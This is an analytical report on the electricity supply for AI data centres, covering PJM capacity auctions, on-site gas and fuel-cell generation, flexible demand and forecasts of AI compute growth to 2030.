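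The last three prices were at or near a temporary cap. PJM estimates that without the cap, the July price would have been $555, but the auction would have secured only 77 MW more from the plants that made offers. A higher price could not have produced new plants in time, since PJM held the auction 23 months before the delivery year and a gas plant takes 44 months. The cap could still do harm in the longer run. PJM argues that it discourages investors and encourages plants to sell to neighbouring regions. In the previous auction, it excluded 810 MW of offers, about an eighth of the shortfall.

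AI companies can easily afford these prices. A 500 MW site would pay

470 MW × $325 × 365 days = about $56 million a year

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues infer from Anthropic's margins that a gigawatt of AI capacity can earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so even at the low end of that range the capacity charge would be about 1% of the site's revenue. The charge is a greater burden for other customers. One energy executive quoted by Utility Dive expected the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW factory to rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028. Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres.

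Other American regions are also running short of grid headroom. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the United States adds about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, while developers will add 21 GW of data centres in 2026 alone. They expect national headroom to turn negative by 2027. That date could be too early, because SemiAnalysis sells the model behind the forecast and data centres rarely draw all the power they are designed for.

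### Why queues overstate demand

The shortfall is the gap between supply and forecast demand, and the forecast may be too high. Asking a utility for power costs little compared with building a data centre, so developers often apply to several utilities while they look for one site. If a developer who needs 500 MW asks three utilities for it, the requests total 1,500 MW. Even if each utility counts only half of its request, the regional forecast rises by 750 MW. According to the IEA, developers also often request a larger connection than a data centre needs at first, then add servers gradually.

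PJM has no queue of its own for large customers and relies on the requests that utilities submit. When utilities ask for firmer commitments, many projects disappear. The utility Exelon cut its estimate of "high probability" data-centre demand by 40%, to 11 GW, after it began asking developers to sign agreements, according to Howland's *Exelon ‘high probability’ data center load falls 40%* (2026).

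PJM's demand forecasts have fallen too. In January 2026, it began counting only projects with firm commitments (Altoona Mirror, 2026) and lowered its forecast for summer 2027 by about 4 GW. That would reduce the year's shortfall from 6.5 GW to about 2.6 GW, according to Utility Dive.

The shortfall for 2028 may shrink further. PJM plans a special purchase in March 2027, with contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of up to $555 per MW per day. It will recalculate how much to buy beforehand (PJM, 2026). The original target was about 6,800 MW, but after utilities lowered their forecasts, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought the amount could be as little as 630 MW, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026).

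If the final figure is close to that, most of the shortfall in July existed only in the forecast. High auction prices don't show that the shortfall was real, because PJM uses the same forecast to decide how much capacity to buy. The market monitor and state consumer advocates have asked PJM to delay the auction it planned for December 2026 until it removes data centres from the forecast, as Howland reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026). They say going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily. But removing all data centres would make the forecast too low, since many are already under construction.

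The long waits for transformers and turbines are better evidence of real demand, because manufacturers usually require a deposit to reserve a production slot. Some of these orders may still be speculative. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report a surge in turbines for resale, which suggests that some buyers ordered more than they could use.

### Are data centres opening late?

Firms that track construction report that much of the data-centre capacity due in 2026 is behind schedule. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis call headlines about delays "often overblown" and expect record construction in 2026. Both could be right, because the trackers compare projects with their announced dates, while SemiAnalysis counts the capacity that opens. For example, if developers announced 30 GW for a year and 40% of it slipped, 18 GW would still open, which would be a record if the previous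 high was 12 GW.

Satellite images support SemiAnalysis on the pace of construction. The IEA used them to estimate that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, equivalent to doubling every year. But images of finished buildings cannot show how much more capacity would have opened if every project had been on time, and the IEA expects some announced projects never to be built.

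SemiAnalysis accepts that connecting to the grid is slow. It cites a connection that slipped from 2027 to 2029, and it expects developers to respond by generating more power on site. Most sites opening in 2026 secured their electricity several years ago, when PJM and other regions still had spare capacity. Grid delays are therefore likely to affect sites planned for 2028 and later more than those opening now.

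## On-site power and flexible demand

Developers can avoid waiting for the grid by building a power plant beside the data centre. They can also agree to draw less power when supply is tight, in return for an earlier or larger grid connection, or spread a training run over several smaller sites. The tracking company Cleanview counted 4.9 GW of on-site gas capacity in operation at American data centres in November 2026, up from about 2 GW in June, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

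Engineers call this behind-the-meter power because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Some sites have no grid connection at all. Others use their own plant until a connection arrives and then keep the plant as a backup, as xAI did with its first Colossus data centre in Memphis. A site can also draw on both its own plant and the grid permanently. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a 1,000 MW data centre with 1,200 MW of generators and permission to draw 250 MW from the grid. If all the generators stop, the data centre has to cut 750 MW of demand or find another supply.

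### Choosing a generator

| Source | Delivery time | Cost per kW | Efficiency | Permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large turbines, combined cycle | After 2030 for new orders | $2,000 | 55–60% | Full air-quality review |
| Small turbines | 1–2 years | $2,000–2,500 | 35–40% | Full review for most large sites |
| Piston engines | 8–20 months | $1,500–2,500 | 40–48% | Full review for most large sites |
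| Fuel cells | Under a year for small orders | $2,900 | 50–55% | Often a simpler air permit |
| Solar with batteries | 1–2 years | Over $6,000 | No fuel | No air permit, but far more land |
| Small nuclear reactors | 2030 or later | Probably over $10,000 | About 33% | Federal nuclear licence |

*U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) gives the cost of combined-cycle plants, and the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives the cost of small turbines. The fuel-cell cost assumes that American Electric Power's $2.65 billion order covers the 900 MW planned for a site in Wyoming. The other costs and most of the efficiencies are rough industry norms.

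Utilities have filled the order books for the large turbines in combined-cycle plants. Some developers buy another customer's place in the queue. Holbrook and colleagues found one such place that sold for 16% above the fixed price of the turbine, or 46% with all costs included.

Small turbines are mostly adapted aircraft engines. Thomas notes in *Bypassing the Grid*, a Cleanview report, that GE Vernova can install a 35 MW trailer-mounted model in 14 days. The developer Crusoe placed its first order in December 2024 and had ten turbines totaling 360 MW ready at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, by January 2026.

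Piston engines are smaller still, and utilities compete for them much less. In January 2026, a developer in West Virginia ordered 2 GW of Caterpillar engines for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027. Each engine produces about 2 MW, so the site needs roughly a thousand, and nobody has run these engines at that scale before.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, so they emit far less nitrogen oxide than combustion does. Bloom Energy makes nearly all the fuel cells on order. In mid-2026 it could produce about 1 GW a year and planned to reach 2 GW a year by year-end, but a single project in New Mexico would need 2.45 GW.

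Solar panels average at most about 30% of their rated output, so 1 GW of steady supply takes at least 3.3 GW of panels, plus about 14 GWh of batteries to last a long night. In the best working example, which is far smaller, Crusoe and Redwood Materials run a data centre in Nevada on 12 MW of solar and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. They report that power was available 99.2% of the time over seven months.

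Nuclear power will take longer. Companies have announced about 45 GW of small reactors for data centres, but the IEA expects the first to start operating around 2030. For now, nuclear deals mostly involve existing plants, such as the 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island that Microsoft's supplier hopes to restart in 2027.

### Air permits and gas supply

American regulators classify a gas plant by the pollution it would emit if it ran at full power all year. Above 250 tons of nitrogen oxides, a plant of small turbines or engines needs a full review, which can add years. The limit for combined-cycle plants is 100 tons. With good pollution controls, a plant might emit 0.1 grams per kWh:

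250 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.1 g per kWh = 219 tonnes, or 241 US tons

A plant of more than about 260 MW would therefore exceed the 250-ton limit. In Dallas and Houston, where the air is already polluted, the limit is 25 tons, which allows only about 26 MW.

The developers of Project Jupiter, the New Mexico site planned for Oracle and OpenAI, tried to stay under the limit by applying for two separate gas plants. After more than 7,000 public comments, they withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year. The state's supreme court paused the permit process for the new design in August. The pipeline company was also supposed to deliver gas in August, but had not started laying pipe. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027.

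Other developers choose a state with easier rules. xAI put the power plant for its second Colossus data centre in Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to a year without an air permit by treating them as temporary equipment, a decision opponents are challenging in federal court. Texas approved a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in under four weeks for a $900 fee, but such a permit does not show that the developer has a customer, financing or a gas supply.

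### How many spare generators a site needs

A gas turbine is available for only 85–95% of the year because of breakdowns and maintenance. The IEA therefore finds that a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, or more, to match the reliability of the grid. The amount depends heavily on the size of each unit. If each of n units is out of service for a share q of the time, independently of the others, the chance that exactly k are out is

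P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! (n − k)!)] × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If q is 5%, four 250 MW turbines can supply 1 GW 81% of the time (0.95⁴), because all four must be working. A fifth turbine raises this to 97.7%, and a sixth to 99.8%. The table shows how much capacity the site needs to meet its full load for a given share of the year.

| Unit size | 99% of the time | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 MW | 6 units, 1.50 GW | 7 units, 1.75 GW | 8 units, 2.00 GW |
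| 50 MW | 24 units, 1.20 GW | 26 units, 1.30 GW | 27 units, 1.35 GW |
| 5 MW | 219 units, 1.10 GW | 222 units, 1.11 GW | 225 units, 1.13 GW |

A site with a few large turbines must plan for two or three failing at once, and each failure removes a quarter of the site's power. In a fleet of 222 small engines, about 11 are out on average, and more than 22 are out at once less than 0.1% of the time. Less reliable machines need more spares. If each 50 MW turbine worked only 85% of the time, the site would need 32 of them, or 1.6 GW, to meet its demand 99.9% of the time.

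The cloud company Nebius has signed a contract with a similar margin. Its supplier will install 328 MW of fuel cells but guarantees only about 250 MW, an overbuild of 31%.

Spare units do not help when one fault stops them all, such as a break in the only gas pipeline. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* describes a "critical power failure" at an on-site turbine plant in Virginia in the summer of 2026, which left the data centre on diesel generators for nearly 24 hours. Operators can protect their sites with a second pipeline or stored fuel, at extra cost.

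### What lower uptime saves

Data centres have traditionally aimed to have power at least 99.999% of the time. Some AI companies now accept much lower reliability, because a training run can save its progress and resume after an interruption. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's AI data centres aim for only 99% and have no backup generators, which cost about $1 million per MW.

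In the table, lowering the target from 99.99% to 99% saves three 50 MW turbines. At the IEA's $2,500 per kW, they would cost $375 million, or $26 million a year in interest at 7%. With 24 turbines, the site is short of power about 0.6% of the time, but usually by only one turbine's output, so it loses 0.035% of its electricity over the year. Thomas estimates that AI data centres earn $10–12 billion per GW each year, which makes the loss worth about $4 million. Accepting the shortages is cheaper, provided that operators can switch off a few servers without stopping the rest.

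On-site power is still expensive. The IEA puts its cost at $180–220 per MWh with turbines that work 85% of the time, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. A 1 GW site running at 70% of capacity uses 6.1 TWh a year, so the difference is $0.7–1.0 billion a year, less than a tenth of the site's revenue. A developer who expects to wait two or three years for a grid connection can therefore justify the extra cost, even though much of the revenue goes to chips.

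### Batteries for sudden swings

Thousands of accelerators often start and stop work together, so their demand can jump faster than a generator can respond. The IEA cites a group of AI servers that went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A 35 MW turbine that can change its output by half its capacity per minute would need about 82 seconds to catch up. A battery would have to supply the difference in the meantime:

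24 MW × 82 seconds ÷ 2 = 984 MJ, or about 0.27 MWh

The battery therefore needs high power but little stored energy. At the first Colossus site, power swings of 10–20 MW several times a second strained the turbines, and xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb them. Batteries also help with permits, because many modern turbines emit much more pollution when their output falls below about half of capacity.

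At sites without a grid connection, circuit breakers may not react to a short circuit if the power comes from batteries, solar panels or fuel cells. A turbine or engine delivers five to ten times its normal current into a short circuit, which trips the breakers, but power electronics limit these other sources to about twice their normal current or less. Sites that rely on them need extra equipment, such as large spinning machines that supply a surge of current.

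The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of such batteries by 2030, up from about 5 GW in 2025, not counting the short-term backup units inside their buildings.

### How much on-site gas to expect

The IEA projects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas at the world's data centres by 2030, which could serve 9 to 20 GW of demand. SemiAnalysis expects far more, forecasting in *US Grid Constraints* that on-site power will supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028. It expects yearly additions of data centres to grow from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. If additions grow at a constant percentage rate, they will reach about 42 GW in 2028, and on-site plants would have to serve more than 21 GW of new demand in that year alone.

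Much of the disagreement is about equipment. The IEA doubts that on-site power is faster at scale, because waits for turbines have reached five years or more and developers also need permits and pipelines. Holbrook and colleagues reply that buyers have moved to engines and fuel cells. They count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year earlier, and 75 GW of binding orders. Martos's figures also show a shift to engines, whose capacity in American data-centre proposals more than tripled in six months, to 45 GW. But more than half of gas projects for data centres have no named manufacturer, and the resale of turbines shows that even a binding order does not guarantee that a plant will be built.

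The forecasts also assume different standards of reliability. The IEA's estimate of demand served allows for enough spare turbines to match the grid's reliability, while SemiAnalysis expects customers to accept more interruptions.

Counts of plants under construction vary widely. The table adds figures from Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

| Source of figures | Date in 2026 | Area | Operating | Under construction |
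|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | March | World | 2 GW | 7.5 GW |
| Thomas | June | United States | 2.0 GW | 1.1 GW |
| Martos | August | United States | Not given | 16.9 GW |
| Newsroom America | November | United States | 4.9 GW | 15.8 GW |

The June and November figures both come from Cleanview, but new construction probably explains only part of the increase. In October, Thomas (2026) wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June, which would make it about 4.4 GW. The November figure may include sites where builders have started on the data centre but not the power plant. The June figure was 7.8 GW with those sites included.

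The operating figure of 4.9 GW is firmer. Project Jupiter plans 2.45 GW of fuel cells for 1.3 GW of computing equipment because it also needs spare units and power for cooling. At that ratio, 4.9 GW of generators could run about 2.6 GW of equipment, close to the 3 GW that Holbrook and colleagues give for the end of 2026. The 4.9 GW is well above the 2.8–3.2 GW that Thomas had forecast for that date, although some of the difference may be plants that Cleanview had previously missed.

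The IEA's range for 2030 looks too low, because reaching it from 5 GW at the end of 2026 requires growth of only 32–52% a year. The figure of 40 GW by the end of 2028 looks too high, because capacity would have to nearly triple two years in a row. Doubling each year would bring capacity to 20 GW in 2028, about the total if developers finished everything in the November count.

### Cutting demand for a few hours a year

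Grids built for peak demand have spare capacity for most of the year. Suppose a region can supply 100 GW after setting aside its reserve, and existing demand exceeds 95 GW for only 50 hours a year. New data centres that draw a constant 5 GW would push demand above 100 GW only in those hours. If the excess averages 2 GW, the data centres have to give up

2 GW × 50 hours = 100 GWh

They would otherwise use 43,800 GWh a year, so they lose 0.23%.

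*Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta et al., 2025), did this calculation for 22 grid areas that serve 95% of American peak demand.

| Share of the new demand's electricity cut | New demand the grid could serve | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

In nearly 90% of the hours with cuts, the new customers could keep at least half their power.

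These figures are an upper limit because the study omits transmission bottlenecks and power plant start-up times. It also assumes that each region has enough supply to meet its forecast peak demand. The study finds room for about 13 GW in PJM at the 0.25% level, but PJM has since missed its reserve target in two auctions. Flexible data centres would neither worsen nor fix that shortage. They would still need substations and transformers, so flexibility shortens the wait only where power plants or transmission lines cause the delay.

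A later Duke study included the cost of building and running power plants. The Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026) reports that flexible data centres would reduce the need for new combined-cycle gas plants by 10–50%, with savings of $40–150 billion over a decade in most scenarios.

A site can cut its grid demand without slowing its chips if it has batteries or generators. A 500 MW site needs 500 MWh of batteries to halve its draw for two hours, which is less than the 678 MWh planned for Meta's site in Bowling Green, Ohio. A site that turns off servers instead, giving up 0.25% of its electricity, would lose about $25–30 million per GW each year based on Thomas's revenue figures, a small fraction of the extra cost of on-site gas.

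There is less evidence from real data centres. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Emerald AI's software cut a cluster's power use by 25% for three hours by slowing less urgent jobs, while the other jobs stayed on schedule. The cluster had 256 GPUs and drew a few hundred kilowatts, about a thousandth of the power of a large AI site. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that flexible demand could free tens of gigawatts, but that commercial and regulatory obstacles will probably slow its adoption.

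Texas has gone furthest in changing its rules. Since July 2026, its grid operator, ERCOT, has let a site with its own new generators connect more demand than the lines could otherwise support if the site accepts a limit on how much power it draws from the grid. For example, a 1,000 MW data centre might agree never to draw more than 100 MW. A site without generators can connect at full size if it lets ERCOT reduce its demand whenever the lines are overloaded, until the grid has been expanded. In December 2025, federal regulators ordered another grid operator, PJM, to write clearer rules for data centres at power plants. The IEA recommends faster connections for customers who accept occasional cuts.

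### Training across several sites

A company that cannot get 1 GW at one site may be able to get 200 MW at each of five. It would still need the same total power, but it could use spare grid capacity that is too small for a giant data centre. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, which contradicts Thomas's statement that all the chips for a training run have to be in one place.

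The main difficulty is the amount of data that the sites have to exchange. After each training step, they combine the changes that each has calculated for the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights and two bytes per change, each site has to send 2 terabytes. A fibre connection that carries 10 terabits per second would take

2 terabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 terabits per second = 1.6 seconds

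Distance adds little delay, since light crosses 1,000 km of fibre in about 5 milliseconds. If a step takes ten seconds, the sites can send most of the data while the chips are still calculating.

Sites with slower connections can exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, eight groups of chips each trained for hundreds of steps before combining their results. The method matched the results of ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data, but on models far smaller than today's leading ones. Less frequent exchanges also make it easier to cut power at one site, because the others can keep working longer before they need its results.

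## How fast AI compute can grow to 2030

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, the world's AI chips would have a rated power of over 700 GW by the end of 2030, more than the United States now generates on average. Growth will almost certainly slow before then, but the stock of AI compute could still be 20 to 50 times larger in 2030 than in 2025.

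### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that by 2030 a company could probably train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations (single additions or multiplications), about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. The forecast covered what would be feasible, not whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow.

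| Limit | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

For power, Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ operations on a cluster that needed 27 MW. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double the work per watt, and the run to last three times as long:

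27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) = about 5.6 GW

It then estimated the power supply. American data centres might reach 90 GW by 2030, with ordinary computing using 60 GW. The largest AI company might have a third of the remaining 30 GW and use 80% of its share, about 8 GW, for one training run.

The central estimate for chips was 100 million H100-equivalents. These would complete 9 × 10²⁹ operations in about 130 days at 40% of their peak speed.

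The data limit follows roughly from two rules of thumb. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and a model learns most efficiently from about 20 tokens per weight. With D tokens, the largest efficient run is therefore

6 × D × (D ÷ 20) = 0.3 × D²

For 400 trillion tokens this gives 5 × 10²⁸ operations, close to the low end of Epoch AI's range.

Latency matters because each training step must finish before the next can start. Developers can process more text per step, but beyond a certain amount, the extra text does little to improve the model.

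### How the forecast has held up

Epoch AI was right that high-bandwidth memory and packaging would limit chip supply, but it greatly underestimated how fast the industry would find power. It expected American AI data centres to reach 30 GW in 2030, an estimate it called conservative and based on growth forecasts of 10–30% a year, mostly from utilities and analysts. The world's AI chips already needed about 30 GW at the end of 2025, and 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That puts the American total near 22 GW in 2025 and past 30 GW in 2026, four years early.

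It also predicted that power would limit compute growth before chips did. In 2026, however, memory and N3 wafers were scarcer than power, because most new sites had secured their electricity years earlier.

Training runs are roughly on course to reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2030. The largest estimate so far, according to Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Getting from there to 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 3.5-fold a year. The compute used to train notable models has grown 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and continuing at that rate would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in mid-2030. However, recent growth appears slower, since GPT-6 Astra used less than twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, released 14 months earlier. The true record may be higher, because about half of notable models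 have no estimate, including many recent leading ones.

### The present trend carried to 2030

New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth then settled at about 2.5-fold a year, so quarterly additions double every nine months. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive. By contrast, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

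Power grows more slowly than compute because leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year. The largest data centres give nearly the same figure: their record for compute has doubled every seven months and their record for power every ten, according to Epoch AI, which implies that compute per watt rises 43% a year. Added power should therefore grow by

2.5 ÷ 1.4 = about 1.8-fold a year

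*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by EPRI (the American electricity industry's research institute) and Epoch AI, assumes efficiency gains of 33–52%, which would give growth of 1.6- to 1.9-fold.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the total tripled during that year, which means two-thirds of the compute was new. The new chips are more efficient, so their share of power would be smaller. If they accounted for 60% of the 30 GW, 2025 added 18 GW and 2026 would add about 32 GW.

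The table extends this to 2030 in three ways. It ignores the retirement of old chips, which would change the totals little.

| Added power after 2026 | Added in 2030 | Total rated power, end of 2030 | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1.8-fold a year, the present trend | 330 GW | 730 GW | 2.2 billion |
| Grows 1.4-fold a year, SemiAnalysis's rate for the United States | 130 GW | 390 GW | 1.0 billion |
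| Stays at 32 GW a year | 32 GW | 190 GW | 0.4 billion |

Even if the industry adds no more power in any later year than in 2026, total compute will grow about 19-fold in five years. At the ratio of chips to operations that Epoch AI used in 2024, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs about 22 million H100-equivalents, which would be 6% of the total in this slowest case. The supply of chips and power is therefore unlikely to prevent such a run by 2030, although a company would still have to pay for it and connect the chips.

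### Why forecasts of power differ so much

Published forecasts for 2030 seem to disagree wildly, partly because they measure different things.

| Forecast | What it covers | Type of power | Figure for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | All the world's data centres | Average | 950 TWh, or 108 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | One leading training run | Peak | 4–16 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | All American AI data centres | Peak | Over 50 GW |
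| SemiAnalysis | New American data centres | Peak | 84 GW added in one year |

The 84 GW would be added in 2030 alone, up from the 21 GW that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect to be added in 2026. If yearly additions grow by a steady percentage between those years, they will total about 236 GW from 2026 through 2030.

Data centres rarely draw all the power they are built for. Experts consulted by Epoch AI put average use at 40–50% of rated capacity, and the Virginia utility Dominion puts it at 60%. At 50%, SemiAnalysis's 236 GW of capacity would draw about 118 GW on average. That is still more than the IEA expects for every data centre in the world, old and new, so converting from peak to average power explains only part of the difference between the two figures.

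The rest of the difference is a disagreement about how much companies will build. At the same 50% average use, AI chips used roughly 90 TWh in 2025, out of 485 TWh for all data centres. If other computing stays level, the IEA's 950 TWh leaves about 555 TWh for AI in 2030, enough for about 127 GW of rated capacity. Staying within that would limit additions to about 19 GW a year after 2026, well below the 32 GW estimated for 2026. At 40% average use, the limit would still be only about 26 GW a year. The IEA's forecast is therefore probably too low unless AI investment falls.

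EPRI's 50 GW also looks too low, because it starts from an estimate of 5 GW for American AI data centres in 2025. Epoch AI's data on chip sales imply about 22 GW at the end of that year. Starting from 22 GW, the United States would pass 50 GW in 2027 in all three cases above. The range for one training run is more plausible, since 4–16 GW is only 2–8% of the total in the slowest case.

### Where the trend would break

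Memory will probably slow growth first. If all new DRAM capacity until 2028 went to high-bandwidth memory, output of that memory could grow about 1.73-fold a year, far less than 2.5-fold. Compute can grow somewhat faster than memory, because Nvidia's Rubin has a faster processor than its B300 but the same 288 GB of memory. SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86% of TSMC's N3 output in 2027, after which only new factories can provide much more.

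Limited power supply would end the trend by about 2028. If added power kept growing 1.8-fold a year, the United States would need about 74 GW for new AI chips in that year alone. The grid adds about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, rising to 20 GW or more by the end of the decade, and factories and homes need some of it. On-site plants would have to supply over 50 GW of the new power that year, but only 4.9 GW of on-site capacity was operating in November 2026. SemiAnalysis's slower growth rate is more plausible, but it would still require on-site capacity to grow faster than recent construction suggests, unless many data centres accept occasional power cuts in return for grid power. Yearly additions will most likely grow at somewhere between that rate and zero.

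### Longer lead times

The more compute a company orders, the further back in the supply chain it has to start. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long this takes.

| One company's investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
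| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI argued that investors would pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earned, and then decide on the next one, rather than risk a thousandfold expansion at once. Longer lead times delay each decision, and the delays accumulate. OpenAI's compute was worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but with the delays Epoch AI expected this around 2035.

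So far, investors have not waited for the next data centres to open before funding more compute, because sales of existing models already gave them evidence. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Spending has grown quickly too. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The argument that investors' caution will slow growth therefore looks weak while revenue is growing this fast. Lead times are still a constraint, since a company that wants a new chip factory in 2030 has to commit to it now.

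### Paying for it

Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is almost 1% of the world's economic output. Spending by the hyperscalers has grown about 70% a year. If total spending did the same, it would reach

$1 trillion × 1.7⁴ = about $8.4 trillion in 2030

This is about a quarter of the present American economy. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so even if spending rises 70% a year, compute grows only about 2.2 times a year, less than the present trend. Spending could keep growing at this rate only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

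The hyperscalers have so far paid for most of their construction out of profits. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to use savings, borrow or sell shares, which makes them depend more on investors' confidence. Epoch AI also studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading AI companies. The two findings are compatible because lenders can support a few more years of rapid growth, but not an indefinite rise in AI's share of the economy.

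### Taking a larger share of existing compute

Leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking compute from other users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. These three and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta probably used less than half in total. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other AI software.

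OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Because its chips also improved, its compute grew about fourfold a year. Anthropic has expanded partly by renting existing chips from a competitor, xAI, which increases Anthropic's compute without adding to the total supply. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

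Such transfers postpone the effects of a hardware slowdown but cannot continue for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic have 20% of the world's compute and grow their compute fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, their share rises by a third each year and passes 80% within five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold, they reach 80% in three years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop at that point, because even constant spending would keep adding compute for years.

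A company can also increase its training compute by shifting compute from its other uses. Epoch AI thinks leading companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year this way for another year or two. That leaves less compute for customers and experiments, so a company whose products are selling well would lose revenue.

### More work from each chip

Raw speed understates how much useful work new chips can do. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Agents read long documents and histories, so they depend heavily on memory speed, which has grown faster than processor speed.

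Demand has probably grown faster still. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens processed has grown about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. This overstates the growth in demand for leading models, because many of the tokens come from small, cheap ones. But rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in 2026, which would be surprising if efficiency gains had kept up with demand.

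Training has also become more efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The training runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, so the gains for leading models may differ.

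Efficiency gains like these reduce the effect of a hardware slowdown on AI timelines. Suppose a new ability requires 1,000 times as much effective compute (compute multiplied by training efficiency), and training efficiency improves 1.9-fold a year.

| Growth in training compute | Time with constant efficiency | Time with efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3-fold a year | 4.7 years | 3.3 years |
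| 2-fold a year | 10 years | 5.2 years |

The slowdown delays the ability by about two years instead of five. The real delay could be longer, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

### Can capability outrun hardware?

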